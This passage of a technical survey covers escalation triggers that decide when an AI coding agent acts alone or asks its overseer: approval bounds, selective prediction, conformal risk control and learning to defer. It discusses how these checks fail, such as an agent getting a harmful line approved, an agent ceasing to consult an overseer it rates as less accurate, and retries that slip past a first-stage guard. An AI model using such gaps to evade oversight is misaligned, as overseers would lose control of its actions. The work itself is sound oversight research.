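A mentor's action gives the agent more information than an overseer's verdict. If only one of 20 possible commands is acceptable, a mentor reveals it by running it, while an agent that proposes commands one at a time might be refused 19 times before finding it. Approval has an advantage when many commands are acceptable, because a developer may approve a solution they would never have thought of. By contrast, Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that their agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take approaches 0 as β approaches 1.

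When a mentor takes over, the step ends with a trusted action, but after an overseer refuses, the agent still has to do something. Refusing the second half of a database migration, for example, may leave the database unusable. A designer who wants to use these theorems for approval therefore has to supply a safe fallback for every situation where the overseer might refuse.

The most important difference is that an overseer has to recognise dangerous actions, whereas a mentor only has to avoid taking them. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who monitors an agent and intervenes may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. For example, a developer who would never write a script that publishes the project's passwords might approve a long script in which one line does so. The precedent theorem makes an exception for actions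 the mentor chooses. With approvals, that exception would cover actions that the agent chose and the overseer allowed, so the agent could still cause an unprecedented disaster by getting a harmful action approved.

The Plaut results carry over most directly if we treat approval as a choice between two actions, "run" and "skip". The situation then includes the proposed command, and the overseer's answer counts as the mentor's action. The overseer must give the same answer whenever the same request recurs in the same situation, and skipping must be the safe fallback. If two requests are close together, giving one the other's verdict must do little harm. Under these conditions, the agent is nearly as safe as it would be if the overseer answered every request, including those the overseer would approve by mistake. The 2025 result also requires that the next situation depend in a fixed way on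 the current one and the action taken. Since the next proposal is now part of the situation, the part of the agent that makes proposals can't keep changing through training.

The imitator's models can supply the bound for the original rule. If they predict the overseer's verdicts, L is the lowest probability of approval that any plausible model gives, and the agent runs the command if L ≥ τ. Using this threshold instead of the imitator's random choice matters when an overseer is inconsistent. Suppose every plausible model agrees that the developer approves a certain command 60% of the time. The imitator would run it 60% of the time, skip it 40% of the time and never ask, because it defers only when its models disagree. Under the threshold rule with τ = 0.9, the agent would escalate every time. This is safer, but it removes the guarantee that questions will become rare.

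Bounding harm instead of approval would avoid relying on the overseer to spot the dangerous line in a script. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) bounds the harm from a proposed action by taking the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm does not exceed this bound at any step. An agent could require both a high lower bound on approval and a low upper bound on harm. The harm bound needs a definition of harm, which Cohen and Hutter designed their agent to do without. It too assumes that the true theory is among those considered.

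## Selective prediction: controlling errors among the actions taken

A bound on harm is only as reliable as the set of theories behind it. Selective prediction avoids this dependence by treating the approval model as a black box that gives each command a score. The designer compares the scores with the developer's past decisions, and lets the agent act alone only on commands whose scores have a good enough record of developer approval.

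### Chow's rule

Selective prediction goes back to the 1950s, when C. K. Chow studied character-reading machines that could decline to classify an unclear character. Chow's rule is to decline whenever the expected loss from answering is higher than the loss from declining. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the formal version. For the coding agent, Chow's rule gives the threshold from the first section, τ = 1 − Q/E, where Q is the loss from asking and E is the loss from a wrong action.

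An agent that can predict refusals can also use a lower cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty is 0.2 for declining to answer and 1 for an error. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and declines in between. A coding agent could likewise drop a command that the developer would almost certainly refuse, instead of asking about it. The developer would get fewer questions, but the agent would never find out if the developer had become more permissive.

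Each further increase in τ prevents fewer errors per question. If the probabilities are right, the developer would refuse about one in five of the commands just above a cut-off of 0.8, so escalating 100 of them prevents about 20 errors. Escalating 100 commands just above 0.99 prevents only about one. In general, the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the error probability at which the rule starts to reject. Chow proved this in 1970, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates it.

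All this assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If an approval model overestimates the chance of approval for deletions but is accurate for test runs, a single τ will allow too many deletions.

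### Choosing a cut-off by testing it

Chow's rule also requires values for Q and E, which are often hard to state. A designer can instead limit the selective risk, here the share of the commands run that the developer would have refused, and choose the rule with the highest action rate within that limit. Alternatively, the designer can fix the action rate and minimise the risk, which suits a developer who has time for only 20 questions a day. Franc and colleagues prove that the solution to both problems, like Chow's rule, is to act when the probability of error is below some cut-off and escalate when it is above.

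*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method for finding a cut-off without knowing these probabilities. It needs only a score for each case and a set of labelled cases that the model didn't see in training. For the coding agent, the method works as follows.

1. Sort the labelled commands by score.
2. Choose a cut-off, and count how many commands score at least that high and how many of those the developer refused.
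3. Use the exact binomial formula to compute an upper bound on the refusal rate above the cut-off.
4. If the bound is within the limit, try a lower cut-off, so that the agent acts more often. Otherwise try a higher one.

With a limit of 5% and δ = 0.05, a cut-off with no refusals above it needs 59 approvals, as before. One refusal raises the required number of commands to 93, and two raise it to 124.

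The score doesn't have to be a probability, because the method uses it only to rank cases. This is useful for language models, whose stated confidence can be a poor guide to their error rate. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) raised the cut-off on stated confidence from 0.5 to 0.9, and errors among the answered questions fell only from 11.5% to 10.3%. If the cut-off is tested, the main effect of a poor ranking is that the agent acts on its own less often. If refusals are spread evenly over all scores and are more common than the limit allows, no cut-off is likely to pass the test, and the agent asks about everything.

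Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used about 25,000 labelled images to choose each cut-off and a similar number to check it, with δ = 0.001. The score was the network's largest output. These are the results for the ResNet-50 network.

| Limit on error rate | Error rate on new images | Share of images answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 26% |
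| 5% | 4.7% | 49% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 65% |
| 25% | 24.5% | 96% |

In an easier version of the task, where the right category only had to be among the network's five best guesses, the network answered 59% of the images with a 2% limit on errors.

A designer who sets the threshold by intuition can also make the agent ask too often. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an agent that made 251 decisions alone at a confidence threshold of 0.5, one of them invalid. If those decisions were independent, the exact upper confidence bound on the error rate is 1.9%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut the action rate from 69% to 44%, even though errors were already rare at 0.5.

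### Why many cut-offs need a correction

The binomial bound has a 5% chance of being wrong for one cut-off chosen in advance. Suppose a designer tests 20 cut-offs, all with true refusal rates slightly above the 5% limit. Each may have nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one bad cut-off passed would be about 64%. Results from the same commands are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but the designer can't assume it is still 5%.

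The simplest correction is the Bonferroni correction from the second section, which divides δ by the number of tests. With 20 cut-offs, each has to pass at 0.0025, which takes 117 approvals without a refusal instead of 59. Geifman and El-Yaniv run fewer tests by halving the range of possible cut-offs each time. A sample of 1,000 labelled commands then needs ten tests, each requiring 104 approvals without a refusal.

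Repeating the whole procedure after every new answer would bring back the problem from the second section, where a bound that the agent keeps recomputing eventually fails. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) controls the selective risk throughout a stream of cases, and its experiments found no violation in 480 streams. The share of cases the method could act on depended heavily on the task. At a 5% risk limit, it answered 72% of the school mathematics problems in one benchmark. On medical exam questions, it answered none until the limit reached 15%, and then answered 29%.

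### Approving a whole workflow

Cho and Sun apply this kind of test to a workflow in which one AI model generates an answer and another verifies it. The verifier scores each answer between 0 and 1 and gives feedback that the generator uses to revise it. A release rule sets the score an answer must reach and the number of rounds allowed. The workflow releases the first answer that reaches the score within those rounds, and otherwise hands the task to a human expert. A coding agent could work the same way, with a reviewing model sending back risky commands for revision before the developer sees them.

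Raising the required score or using fewer rounds doesn't always reduce errors, because either change can alter the final answer. On a set of hard questions, extra rounds raised the error rate when the required score was 0.90. Of the answers that reached that score in the first round, 13.5% were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that first reached it later. When the required score was 1.00, the error rate fell from 6.3% with one round to 1.5% with ten. The designer therefore has to test each combination.

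For each pilot task, Cho and Sun pick a required score at random and run the workflow until an answer reaches that score or the rounds run out. An expert judges the answers that pass. If an answer passes in round four, the judgment counts toward every rule with the same required score and a limit of four rounds or more, since all of them would have released that answer. Collection stops after a fixed number of judgments.

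For each rule, the binomial test then computes a p-value, the probability of seeing so few errors if the rule's true error rate were exactly at the limit α:

p = Pr(Bin(R, α) ≤ B),

where R is the number of answers the rule would have released, B is how many of those were wrong, and Bin(R, α) is the number of errors in R independent answers that are each wrong with probability α.

Cho and Sun correct for multiple tests with the weighted Holm method, which wastes less of δ than Bonferroni's. Before collecting any data, they give each rule a weight, and the weights add up to 1. They order the rules by p-value divided by weight, and approve the first if

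p ≤ δ × (its weight ÷ total weight of the rules not yet approved).

They then remove that rule's weight from the total, which makes the next rule's test easier, and continue until a rule fails. Their main experiment combined three required scores with ten round limits, giving 30 rules. The three rules that allow all ten rounds share a third of the weight because they automate the most at each required score. At α = 5% and δ = 10%, a single test would need 45 releases without an error. A rule tested first needs 88 if it allows ten rounds and 118 if it allows fewer.

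The method picks the approved rule with the highest estimated automation rate. If no rule is approved, every task goes to an expert. The method can safely use the same data to make this choice because the correction covers all the approvals at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error rate among released answers is at most α. The proof doesn't depend on how the two models work, but it requires the models and the mix of tasks to stay the same after the pilot.

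The case study used MultiHiertt, a set of questions about financial reports that often require combining figures from several tables. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini wrote the answers and a stronger model, gpt-6-luna, checked them. After ten rounds, 11.35% of the answers were still wrong, so releasing them all would have exceeded the 5% limit. Cho and Sun repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of judgments and tested the chosen rules on 1,000 other questions.

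| Method | Tasks automated | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tested rule, 1,000 judgments | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Tested rule, 3,000 judgments | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Tested rule, 5,000 judgments | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three scores in a row of 1.00 | 1.30% | 0.00% |

The heuristics in the lower half release an answer after several consecutive high scores and use no expert judgments. All four that Cho and Sun tried at 0.90 or 0.95 broke the limit, and the two at 1.00 automated almost nothing.

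The rise from 2.50% to 24.17% came from approving the same rule more often. That rule releases the first answer to score 1.00 within ten rounds, and it automates 25% of the tasks whenever the method approves it. With 1,000 judgments, the method approved the rule in three of the 30 repetitions and escalated everything in the other 27. With 5,000 judgments, it approved the rule in 29. A designer could have guessed this rule without any judgments, but would have had no assurance that it was safe.

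Experts spent much of their effort on rules that could never pass. Only a quarter of tasks reached a score of 1.00, while more than four fifths reached the lower scores, so fewer than about 130 of the first 1,000 judgments concerned the rule that the method approved. A designer who suspected in advance that only the strictest score would work could test that score alone and save most of the experts' time.

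Cho and Sun also show that the number of judgments needed grows as the inverse square of the gap between a rule's error rate and the limit, and that no method can avoid this. In a simulation with a 10% limit, a rule with a 5% error rate needed 600 judgments to reach its automation target reliably, while a rule with a 9% error rate needed 16,300. On the hard questions, the best rule had an error rate of only 1.5%, yet 800 judgments were never enough to approve it at a 5% limit, and were enough in 22 of 30 repetitions at a 10% limit.

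This study used corrected benchmark answers in place of experts, so it didn't test how well the method works when people disagree or make mistakes.

### Cases that come in groups

The binomial test assumes that labelled cases are independent, which is often false for agents. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) study how much of the grading of agents' work an AI judge can take over. In one of their datasets, agents attempted the same web tasks many times, and attempts at the same task tended to succeed or fail together. With the error limit set at 20%, the standard binomial test approved automatic verdicts on 98% of the attempts. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the set of tasks at random, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the draws, although the test should have allowed this in at most 5%.

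Grouping can make the effective sample size much smaller than the number of observations. The researchers estimated that 520 terminal sessions covering 13 tasks carried about as much information as 30 independent sessions. A developer's approvals probably cluster similarly by project.

Gan and colleagues resample whole tasks instead of single attempts. They try 40 cut-offs and approve each one only if its error rate stays within the limit in all but a fraction δ/40 of the resamples. In simulations, an approved cut-off exceeded the error limit in at most 1% of trials, even with 20 tasks. Stricter methods, such as using only one attempt per task, approved no cut-off in any of the seven collections.

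The resampling test is an approximation, however, and it has the same flaw as the resampled ensemble in the second section. If there are no errors above a cut-off, every resample has an error rate of zero, so the cut-off passes even if there are very few cases above it. Requiring the binomial test's minimum number of cases as well would be sensible.

### An average over the commands the agent runs

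The guarantee for a tested cut-off involves two probabilities. The failure probability δ bounds the chance that an unlucky sample of labelled commands produces a rule that breaks the limit α. Such a rule would stay in use for every later command. The limit α applies to the average error rate over all the commands that the rule will run. Neither δ nor α is the probability that the developer would approve a particular command.

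Suppose the developer would refuse 1% of one group of commands, which makes up 80% of the total, and 20% of the rest. If the agent runs everything, the refusal rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%.

This is within a 5% limit, so the rule with the highest action rate runs everything, including commands that the developer would refuse one time in five. Chow's rule with τ = 0.95 would escalate those commands. Franc and colleagues prove that, in general, the best rule under a risk limit has a cut-off on the error probability of a single case that is never stricter than the limit on the average, and is often more lenient. The low error rate on safe commands offsets the higher rate on risky ones, much as harmless test runs could offset a deletion under the cumulative budget of a conservative bandit. A lower error rate on the safe commands therefore lets the agent take more risk elsewhere.

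The same thing can happen inside a single action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) considers an agent that pays an invoice. If a method averages errors over all the fields the agent fills in, the average can stay within its limit even when the error rate for a rare but dangerous field, such as the recipient's account, is too high. The paper therefore sets a separate limit for each kind of field. A designer could also set separate limits for deletions, or for commands just above the cut-off, where the approval model is least confident. Each group then needs enough labelled commands for its own test, and the guarantee still covers only the average error within that group.

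The simplest conformal methods limit errors as a share of all commands. A limit on selective risk is stricter because it counts errors as a share of only the commands the agent runs. An agent that ran 10% of commands and got half of those wrong would meet a 5% limit on errors across all commands, but its selective risk would be 50%.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the cost of asking as fixed, however good the answer is. *Learning to defer* also takes into account how often the human is right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if an error costs the same whoever makes it, the best policy is to defer when

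the model's probability for its best answer ≤ the probability that the expert is right.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a library upgrade won't break the project. It should decide alone rather than ask a tired developer who judges such upgrades correctly 85% of the time, but it should ask a specialist who is right 97% of the time. The designer can also add a penalty for using the expert's time.

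Mozannar and Sontag train a model's answers and its decision to defer to an expert together, by adding "defer" as one more possible output. Training rewards the correct answer, and also rewards deferring on cases where the expert was right. They give an example to show that training the model first, then comparing its estimated confidence with the expert's, can fail. The cases in the example fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple model fitted to both groups does badly on both, whereas it could have mastered the smaller group and left the larger one to the expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later work that extends joint training to several experts.

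Learning to defer needs a correct answer that is independent of the expert, such as whether the upgrade breaks the project. If the agent is predicting approval, the overseer is right by definition, so comparing the agent's accuracy with the overseer's always favours asking. The agent's only reason to act alone is then to save the overseer's time, which leads back to Chow's rule. This difference matters for oversight because an agent that learns to defer may stop consulting a developer it estimates to be less accurate than itself, even about commands that the developer would refuse. That may be acceptable for factual questions, but not when the agent needs the developer's permission.

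### Escalating midway through a task

The methods so far decide before an action or after a finished answer. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) lets a small language model hand over to a larger one partway through an answer. At each step, the method estimates the probability that the small model's finished answer will be correct. It updates this estimate by Bayes' rule, using signals such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. It learns from labelled examples how strongly each signal points to success or failure.

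Suppose the larger model is right with probability q, handing over costs γ, each further step by the small model costs κ, and a wrong answer costs E. Handing over now has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)E. Finishing the remaining T − t steps costs (T − t)κ + (1 − B)E. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

B < q − γ/E + (T − t)κ/E.

If the helper is always right, the threshold at the last step is 1 − γ/E, which is the same formula as τ, with γ as the penalty for asking.

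The formula compares handing over now with finishing alone, and leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, the small model was right 60% of the time, but the threshold at the first of its 40 steps was 0.828. The model therefore handed over 62% of the tasks after a single step. Shaikh also computes an optimal-stopping rule, working backwards from the last step, that includes the value of waiting. Its thresholds stay between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end, then jump to 0.75. This rule reached 96.0% accuracy while escalating 40% of tasks, while the formula reached 93.4% and escalated 68%.

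Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 short programming tasks, using the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks, and the large one 80.9%. With escalation at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the pair solved 74.7%. The small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair generated slightly less text in total than the small model would have alone. That measure understates the computation used, because it counts a word from the large model the same as one from the small model. The experiment didn't test the optimal-stopping rule.

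Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, use a similar handover for agents that operate a desktop computer. They compare the weak agent's internal activations with those from its past successes and failures, and escalate when they look more like the failures. They choose the cut-offs to escalate a target share of tasks, so the method does not limit the error rate on the tasks that the weak agent keeps. With Claude Opus 5 as the strong agent, one pair completed 73.7% of tasks at 19% lower cost than Opus alone, which completed 72.9%.

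In both systems the helper is a stronger model, and the estimate is of whether an action will succeed, not whether an overseer would allow it. A coding agent can be certain that its script will erase a server as intended, even though its overseer might not allow it. Waiting to escalate is also riskier for an agent that acts as it goes. Shaikh's low early thresholds make sense when a mistake does no harm until the final answer, but a coding agent may already have deleted something by the time its confidence drops.

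## Conformal abstention: error control without a model of approval

Unlike LEASH, conformal methods limit the average error rate, and they do so even if the scores they rely on are inaccurate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing these methods in the late 1990s.

### A set of plausible verdicts

*Split conformal prediction* produces a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. For the coding agent, the possible answers are "approve" and "refuse". Suppose the designer has the developer's verdicts on 99 past commands that the approval model didn't see in training, and wants the set to contain the true verdict 95% of the time.

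1. Score each possible verdict as 1 minus the probability that the approval model gives it. A high score marks a surprising verdict.
2. For each past command, record the score of the verdict that the developer actually gave.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest, q. With n cases and an error limit α, this is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new command, put every verdict that scores at most q into the set.

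The agent runs the command only if the set contains "approve" alone. If q is 0.7, a verdict needs a predicted probability of at least 0.3 to enter the set.

| Predicted probability of approval | Set | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | approve | runs the command |
| 0.6 | approve, refuse | escalates |
| 0.2 | refuse | escalates, or drops the command |

The set can also be empty. If q is 0.3 and the predicted probability of approval is 0.6, neither verdict qualifies, and the agent should escalate.

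The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new command is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, the score of its true verdict is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds q only if it is among the top five, so the set misses the true verdict at most 5% of the time. The set must miss the true verdict for the agent to run a command that the developer would refuse, so the agent does this at most 5% of the time.

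Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used this trigger in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions in everyday language. A language model lists four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. The robot acts if the conformal set contains only one option, and otherwise asks a person to choose. If it is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, it should ask which one.

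In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of tasks and asked for help in 67%. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, a worse model that was biased toward the last options in the list, KnowNo still planned correctly in 87% of tasks because it asked for help more often, in 86% of them.

Tasks with several steps need a different calibration, because each step changes what the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to any of its correct steps. A cut-off low enough to include that step also includes the task's other correct steps, so the guarantee covers the whole task. When a robot arm sorted toy food with a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at least once in 92% of the tasks.

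### Conformal risk control

The prediction set treats both kinds of error alike. If it contains only "refuse" when the developer would have approved, the cost is an unnecessary question, yet this error uses up part of the 5%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, generalise the method so that a designer can choose which errors to count. For the coding agent, let the loss be 1 if it runs a command that the developer would refuse, and 0 otherwise. The agent runs every command that scores at or above a cut-off, where a high score now means that approval is likely. The method picks the lowest cut-off that satisfies

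(number of past losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 past commands and a 5% limit, the number of losses k must satisfy (k + 1)/100 ≤ 0.05. This allows at most four commands that the agent would have run but the developer refused.

Suppose the developer's verdict on the new command were also known. The method could then choose the lowest cut-off with at most five losses among all 100 commands. Under exchangeability, the new command is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss would be at most 5/100. Because the real verdict is unknown, the method counts the new command as a loss and allows at most four losses among the other 99. The resulting cut-off is at least as strict as the one chosen with the verdict known. A stricter cut-off can turn an action into a question but never the reverse, so it can't increase the loss. The expected loss under the real cut-off is therefore also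 at most 5%.

At a 5% limit, the method needs only 19 past commands, provided the agent would have made no mistakes on them. The binomial test in the previous section needs 59 commands above the cut-off. Conformal risk control needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average error rate over possible calibration sets and over all commands, including those the agent escalates.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used the rule to decide when a language model should say "I don't know". They scored each answer by sampling ten more answers to the same question and counting how many agreed with the first. They compared this score with one based on the probability of the answer's text, using Google's Gemini Pro. Counting agreement led to fewer abstentions on a dataset with long answers and about as many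 on short trivia questions. It cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time, and a coding agent that consulted its approval model ten times would have the same weakness.

### Always wrong and still within the limit

An agent that acts on 5% of commands and is wrong every time satisfies a 5% limit on all commands. In the calibration set of 99, it could run just four commands, all of which the developer refused, and still pass. In general, the share of actions that are wrong can be as high as

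α ÷ action rate,

which is 10% for an agent that acts half the time.

The limit can also have no effect. If the developer refused only four of the 99 past commands, the rule lets the agent run every command, whatever the scores are.

KnowNo's success rate has the same ambiguity, because it combines tasks the robot planned alone with tasks where a person helped. With GPT-3.5, the system planned alone in 14% of tasks, and planning failed in 13%. These figures are consistent with the system being wrong nearly every time it didn't ask for help.

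*CORA* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone. A "Guardian" model gives each proposed tap, swipe or text entry a risk score between 0 and 1, and the agent executes the action if the score is below a calibrated cut-off. The loss counts harmful actions as a share of all proposed steps, so a 1% limit doesn't guarantee that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, although Feng and colleagues write that it does.

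The choice of measure can change which system looks safer. On 150 tasks that test for misuse, planted instructions and mistakes, harmful actions made up 4.37% of all steps with CORA and 3.58% with the underlying phone agent alone. As a share of executed steps, they made up 5.34% with CORA and 6.42% without it. CORA looks worse on the first measure and better on the second because it executed far more of the steps (79.8% against 44.4%).

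On 1,075 other held-out steps with a 5% limit, the calibrated cut-off was 0.952. CORA executed 89.95% of the steps, and 2.42% of all steps were both harmful and executed, well within the limit. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 would have executed 85.77% of the steps, with 0.56% both harmful and executed. The calibrated rule therefore executed an additional 4.18% of all steps, and about 44% of these additional actions were harmful. By the formula from the first section, they would be worth taking only if a harmful action were at most slightly more than twice as bad as a question. The rule allows them because it maximizes the action rate within the limit.

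CORA also keeps the user's original instruction fixed, so text on the screen can't replace it. Without this protection, the calibration had to lower the maximum risk score from 0.952 to 0.378 to stay within the limit.

CORA sends the actions that the Guardian rejects to a second model, which can ask the user to confirm, tell the agent to reconsider, or abort. In a test of this second stage at the calibrated cut-off, the share of steps that were both harmful and executed was 5.67%, above the limit. The share of executed steps was also higher, at 93.30%, so the second model probably let through some actions that the Guardian had stopped. If an agent can retry or appeal after a rejection, its designer should calibrate the whole process, since a guarantee for the first stage doesn't cover later stages.

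### Limiting errors among the actions taken

The third step of the proof fails if we try to remedy this by dividing the number of wrong actions by the number of actions instead of the number of commands, because a stricter cut-off can then increase the error rate. Suppose the agent runs 100 commands and the developer would refuse four of them, for an error rate of 4%. A stricter cut-off might remove 60 good commands and no bad ones, leaving four errors in 40, or 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can exceed its limit by an arbitrary amount when a stricter cut-off can increase the loss.

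Angelopoulos (2026) avoids this problem in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. With a 5% limit, each wrong action has a loss of 0.95, each correct action has a loss of −0.05, and each question has a loss of zero. The share of actions that are wrong is within the limit if the average loss is zero or less. It therefore takes 19 correct actions to offset one mistake, much like the running budget of a conservative bandit.

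The method then needs a safety margin that depends on how much the result changes when one case is removed from the calibration set. The margin is small if the score ranks cases well, because the error rate crosses the limit at one clear point. If the error rate stays close to the limit over a wide range of cut-offs, one case can move the cut-off a long way. In a test on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90%, the margin was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was just below 90% without the margin and slightly above with it. Angelopoulos estimates the margin by resampling but has not yet proved that this estimate is reliable.

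A second approach considers a batch of cases together. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, limit the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of bad outputs among those that the method accepts. For a coding agent with a queue of m commands, it would work like this:

1. Train a model on part of the labelled commands to predict approval, and keep the rest for calibration.
2. For each new command, count the refused calibration commands that score at least as high. Add 1 and divide by n + 1 to get its p-value.
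3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most αk/m.
4. Run the k commands with the smallest p-values and escalate the others.

Suppose the queue holds 20 commands, the calibration set holds 99 refused commands, and the limit is 5%. The smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which a command gets if it scores higher than every refused one. If only one command in the queue has this p-value and the others have far higher ones, it fails, because its p-value would have to be at most 0.05 × 1/20 = 0.0025. If four commands have it, all four pass, because the threshold for the fourth is 0.05 × 4/20 = 0.01. Whether the agent may run a command therefore depends on what else is in the queue.

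When the queue holds only one command, its p-value must be at most 0.05, which means that at most four refused calibration commands score as high as it does. This is the same rule as in conformal risk control, and it has the same flaw. The false discovery rate counts a batch with no accepted commands as having no errors, so an agent that accepts one command in 5% of batches, and is wrong each time, still meets the limit. The method suits an agent that prepares a long list of commands overnight better than one that must decide on each command as it comes up.

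Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions. At a 5% limit, it accepted about half of the good answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat and almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. Accepting every answer that the model rated at least 95% likely to be right exceeded the limit, because the models were overconfident. The method also stayed within its limits on computer-written X-ray reports, although it accepted a smaller share of the good ones. A few hundred labelled cases were enough in both tests. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) develops related guarantees for accepted cases when harm is a matter of degree.

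### Separate limits for separate roles

The invoice example in the previous section showed that an overall limit can hide errors in one field. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* also shows that if one role accounts for a share p of all fields, an overall limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/p in that role. In the paper's data, about 12% of fields were "targets", such as a recipient or a bank account, so an overall limit of 1% could allow errors in about 8% of targets.

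The paper applies conformal risk control to each role separately. An error occurs when untrusted text, such as an attacker's email, changes a field against the user's wishes and the controller lets the change through. The score measures how much more closely the field's value resembles the untrusted text than the user's request. If a value scores too high, the controller can restore a trusted value, abstain or escalate.

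The experiments replayed recorded runs of six language models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. On InjecAgent, a controller with a 10% limit on its overall error rate kept that rate to 2.9%, but it let through every target field that the attackers had changed. On AgentDojo, with separate limits, no attacks succeeded, whereas 39.7% succeeded when there was no defence.

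This protection reduced the share of tasks the agents completed from 35.1% with no defence to 9.9% when the controller rejected every suspicious call, or 25.2% when it restored trusted values instead. With a simpler defence that rejected suspicious calls using a fixed threshold for each argument, the agents completed 27.2% of tasks and 2.1% of attacks succeeded. These completion rates are estimates, because the replays didn't let the agents try another approach after a rejection. Most of the robustness to new conditions came from separating the roles. Fixed cut-offs for each role stayed within a 2% limit on targets as reliably as conformal ones when neither had fresh data.

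Separate limits also need enough data for each role. Because the rule adds 1 to the number of losses, it can't certify a limit below 1/(n + 1) from n calibration cases, so a 1% limit needs at least 99 cases. Each model had between 145 and 531 target fields for calibration but at most 22 credential fields, such as passwords. The paper therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, which gives a guarantee for the pool but not for credentials alone. A developer who wanted a 1% limit on deletions would need at least 99 labelled deletions, and the agent could not have run any that the developer refused.

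### What the averages cover

All the conformal guarantees above assume exchangeability. Independent commands from one stable source meet this condition, as does a random sample from a fixed list.

A coding agent's own log usually doesn't satisfy exchangeability. Once the agent is in use, the developer gives verdicts only on the commands it escalates, which are the ones with low scores. A designer who recalibrated on those verdicts alone would find no errors above the current cut-off, because there would be no verdicts there. The rule would then lower the cut-off, and could do so again at every recalibration. The random spot checks suggested for SafeOpt would prevent this if the designer also corrected for how often the agent samples each kind of command. Weighted and adaptive versions of the method can handle some departures from exchangeability, but they still need accurate verdicts. KnowNo's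 guarantee likewise assumes that people answer faithfully.

The 5% limit is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer could have drawn. Suppose the 99 commands are independent, no two have the same score, and the developer refuses enough of them for the limit to matter. About 44% of calibration sets then produce a cut-off with a true error rate above 5%, and one in 20 produces a rate above 9%. A designer who calibrates once and uses the result for months may want a guarantee for that particular cut-off. To be 95% confident that its error rate is at most 5%, the designer would have to set it so that the agent runs only one refused command among the 99, instead of four. Ren and colleagues make this kind of adjustment with 400 calibration cases and 99% confidence, where guaranteeing 85% success means calibrating for about 89%.

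Even this stronger guarantee is an average over commands. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which uses calibrated abstention to decide when a group of language models should escalate to a person, warns that its method doesn't guarantee safety for individual cases or subgroups. When the conformal set contains only "approve", the command's true chance of approval may be below 95%, and could be well below the threshold τ. Barber's result in the second section explains why more calibration data can't generally fix this when commands never repeat.

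## What changes in the actions or the overseer do to each trigger

Exchangeability fails when new cases differ from the ones a designer used to fit the trigger. For a coding agent, this *distribution shift* can happen because the project starts to need different commands or the developer's standards change. The trigger can also cause a shift by changing which commands the agent proposes and which verdicts the trigger receives.

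### New kinds of command

Suppose an agent runs every routine command and the 20% of destructive commands that its approval model scores highest. The developer would refuse 1% of the routine commands and 30% of the destructive ones it runs. At first, 10% of all commands are destructive, but the share rises to 50% when the team starts to clear out old servers.

| | 10% destructive | 50% destructive |
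|---|---|---|
| Action rate | 92% | 60% |
| Unwanted commands run, as a share of all commands | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Selective risk | 1.6% | 5.8% |

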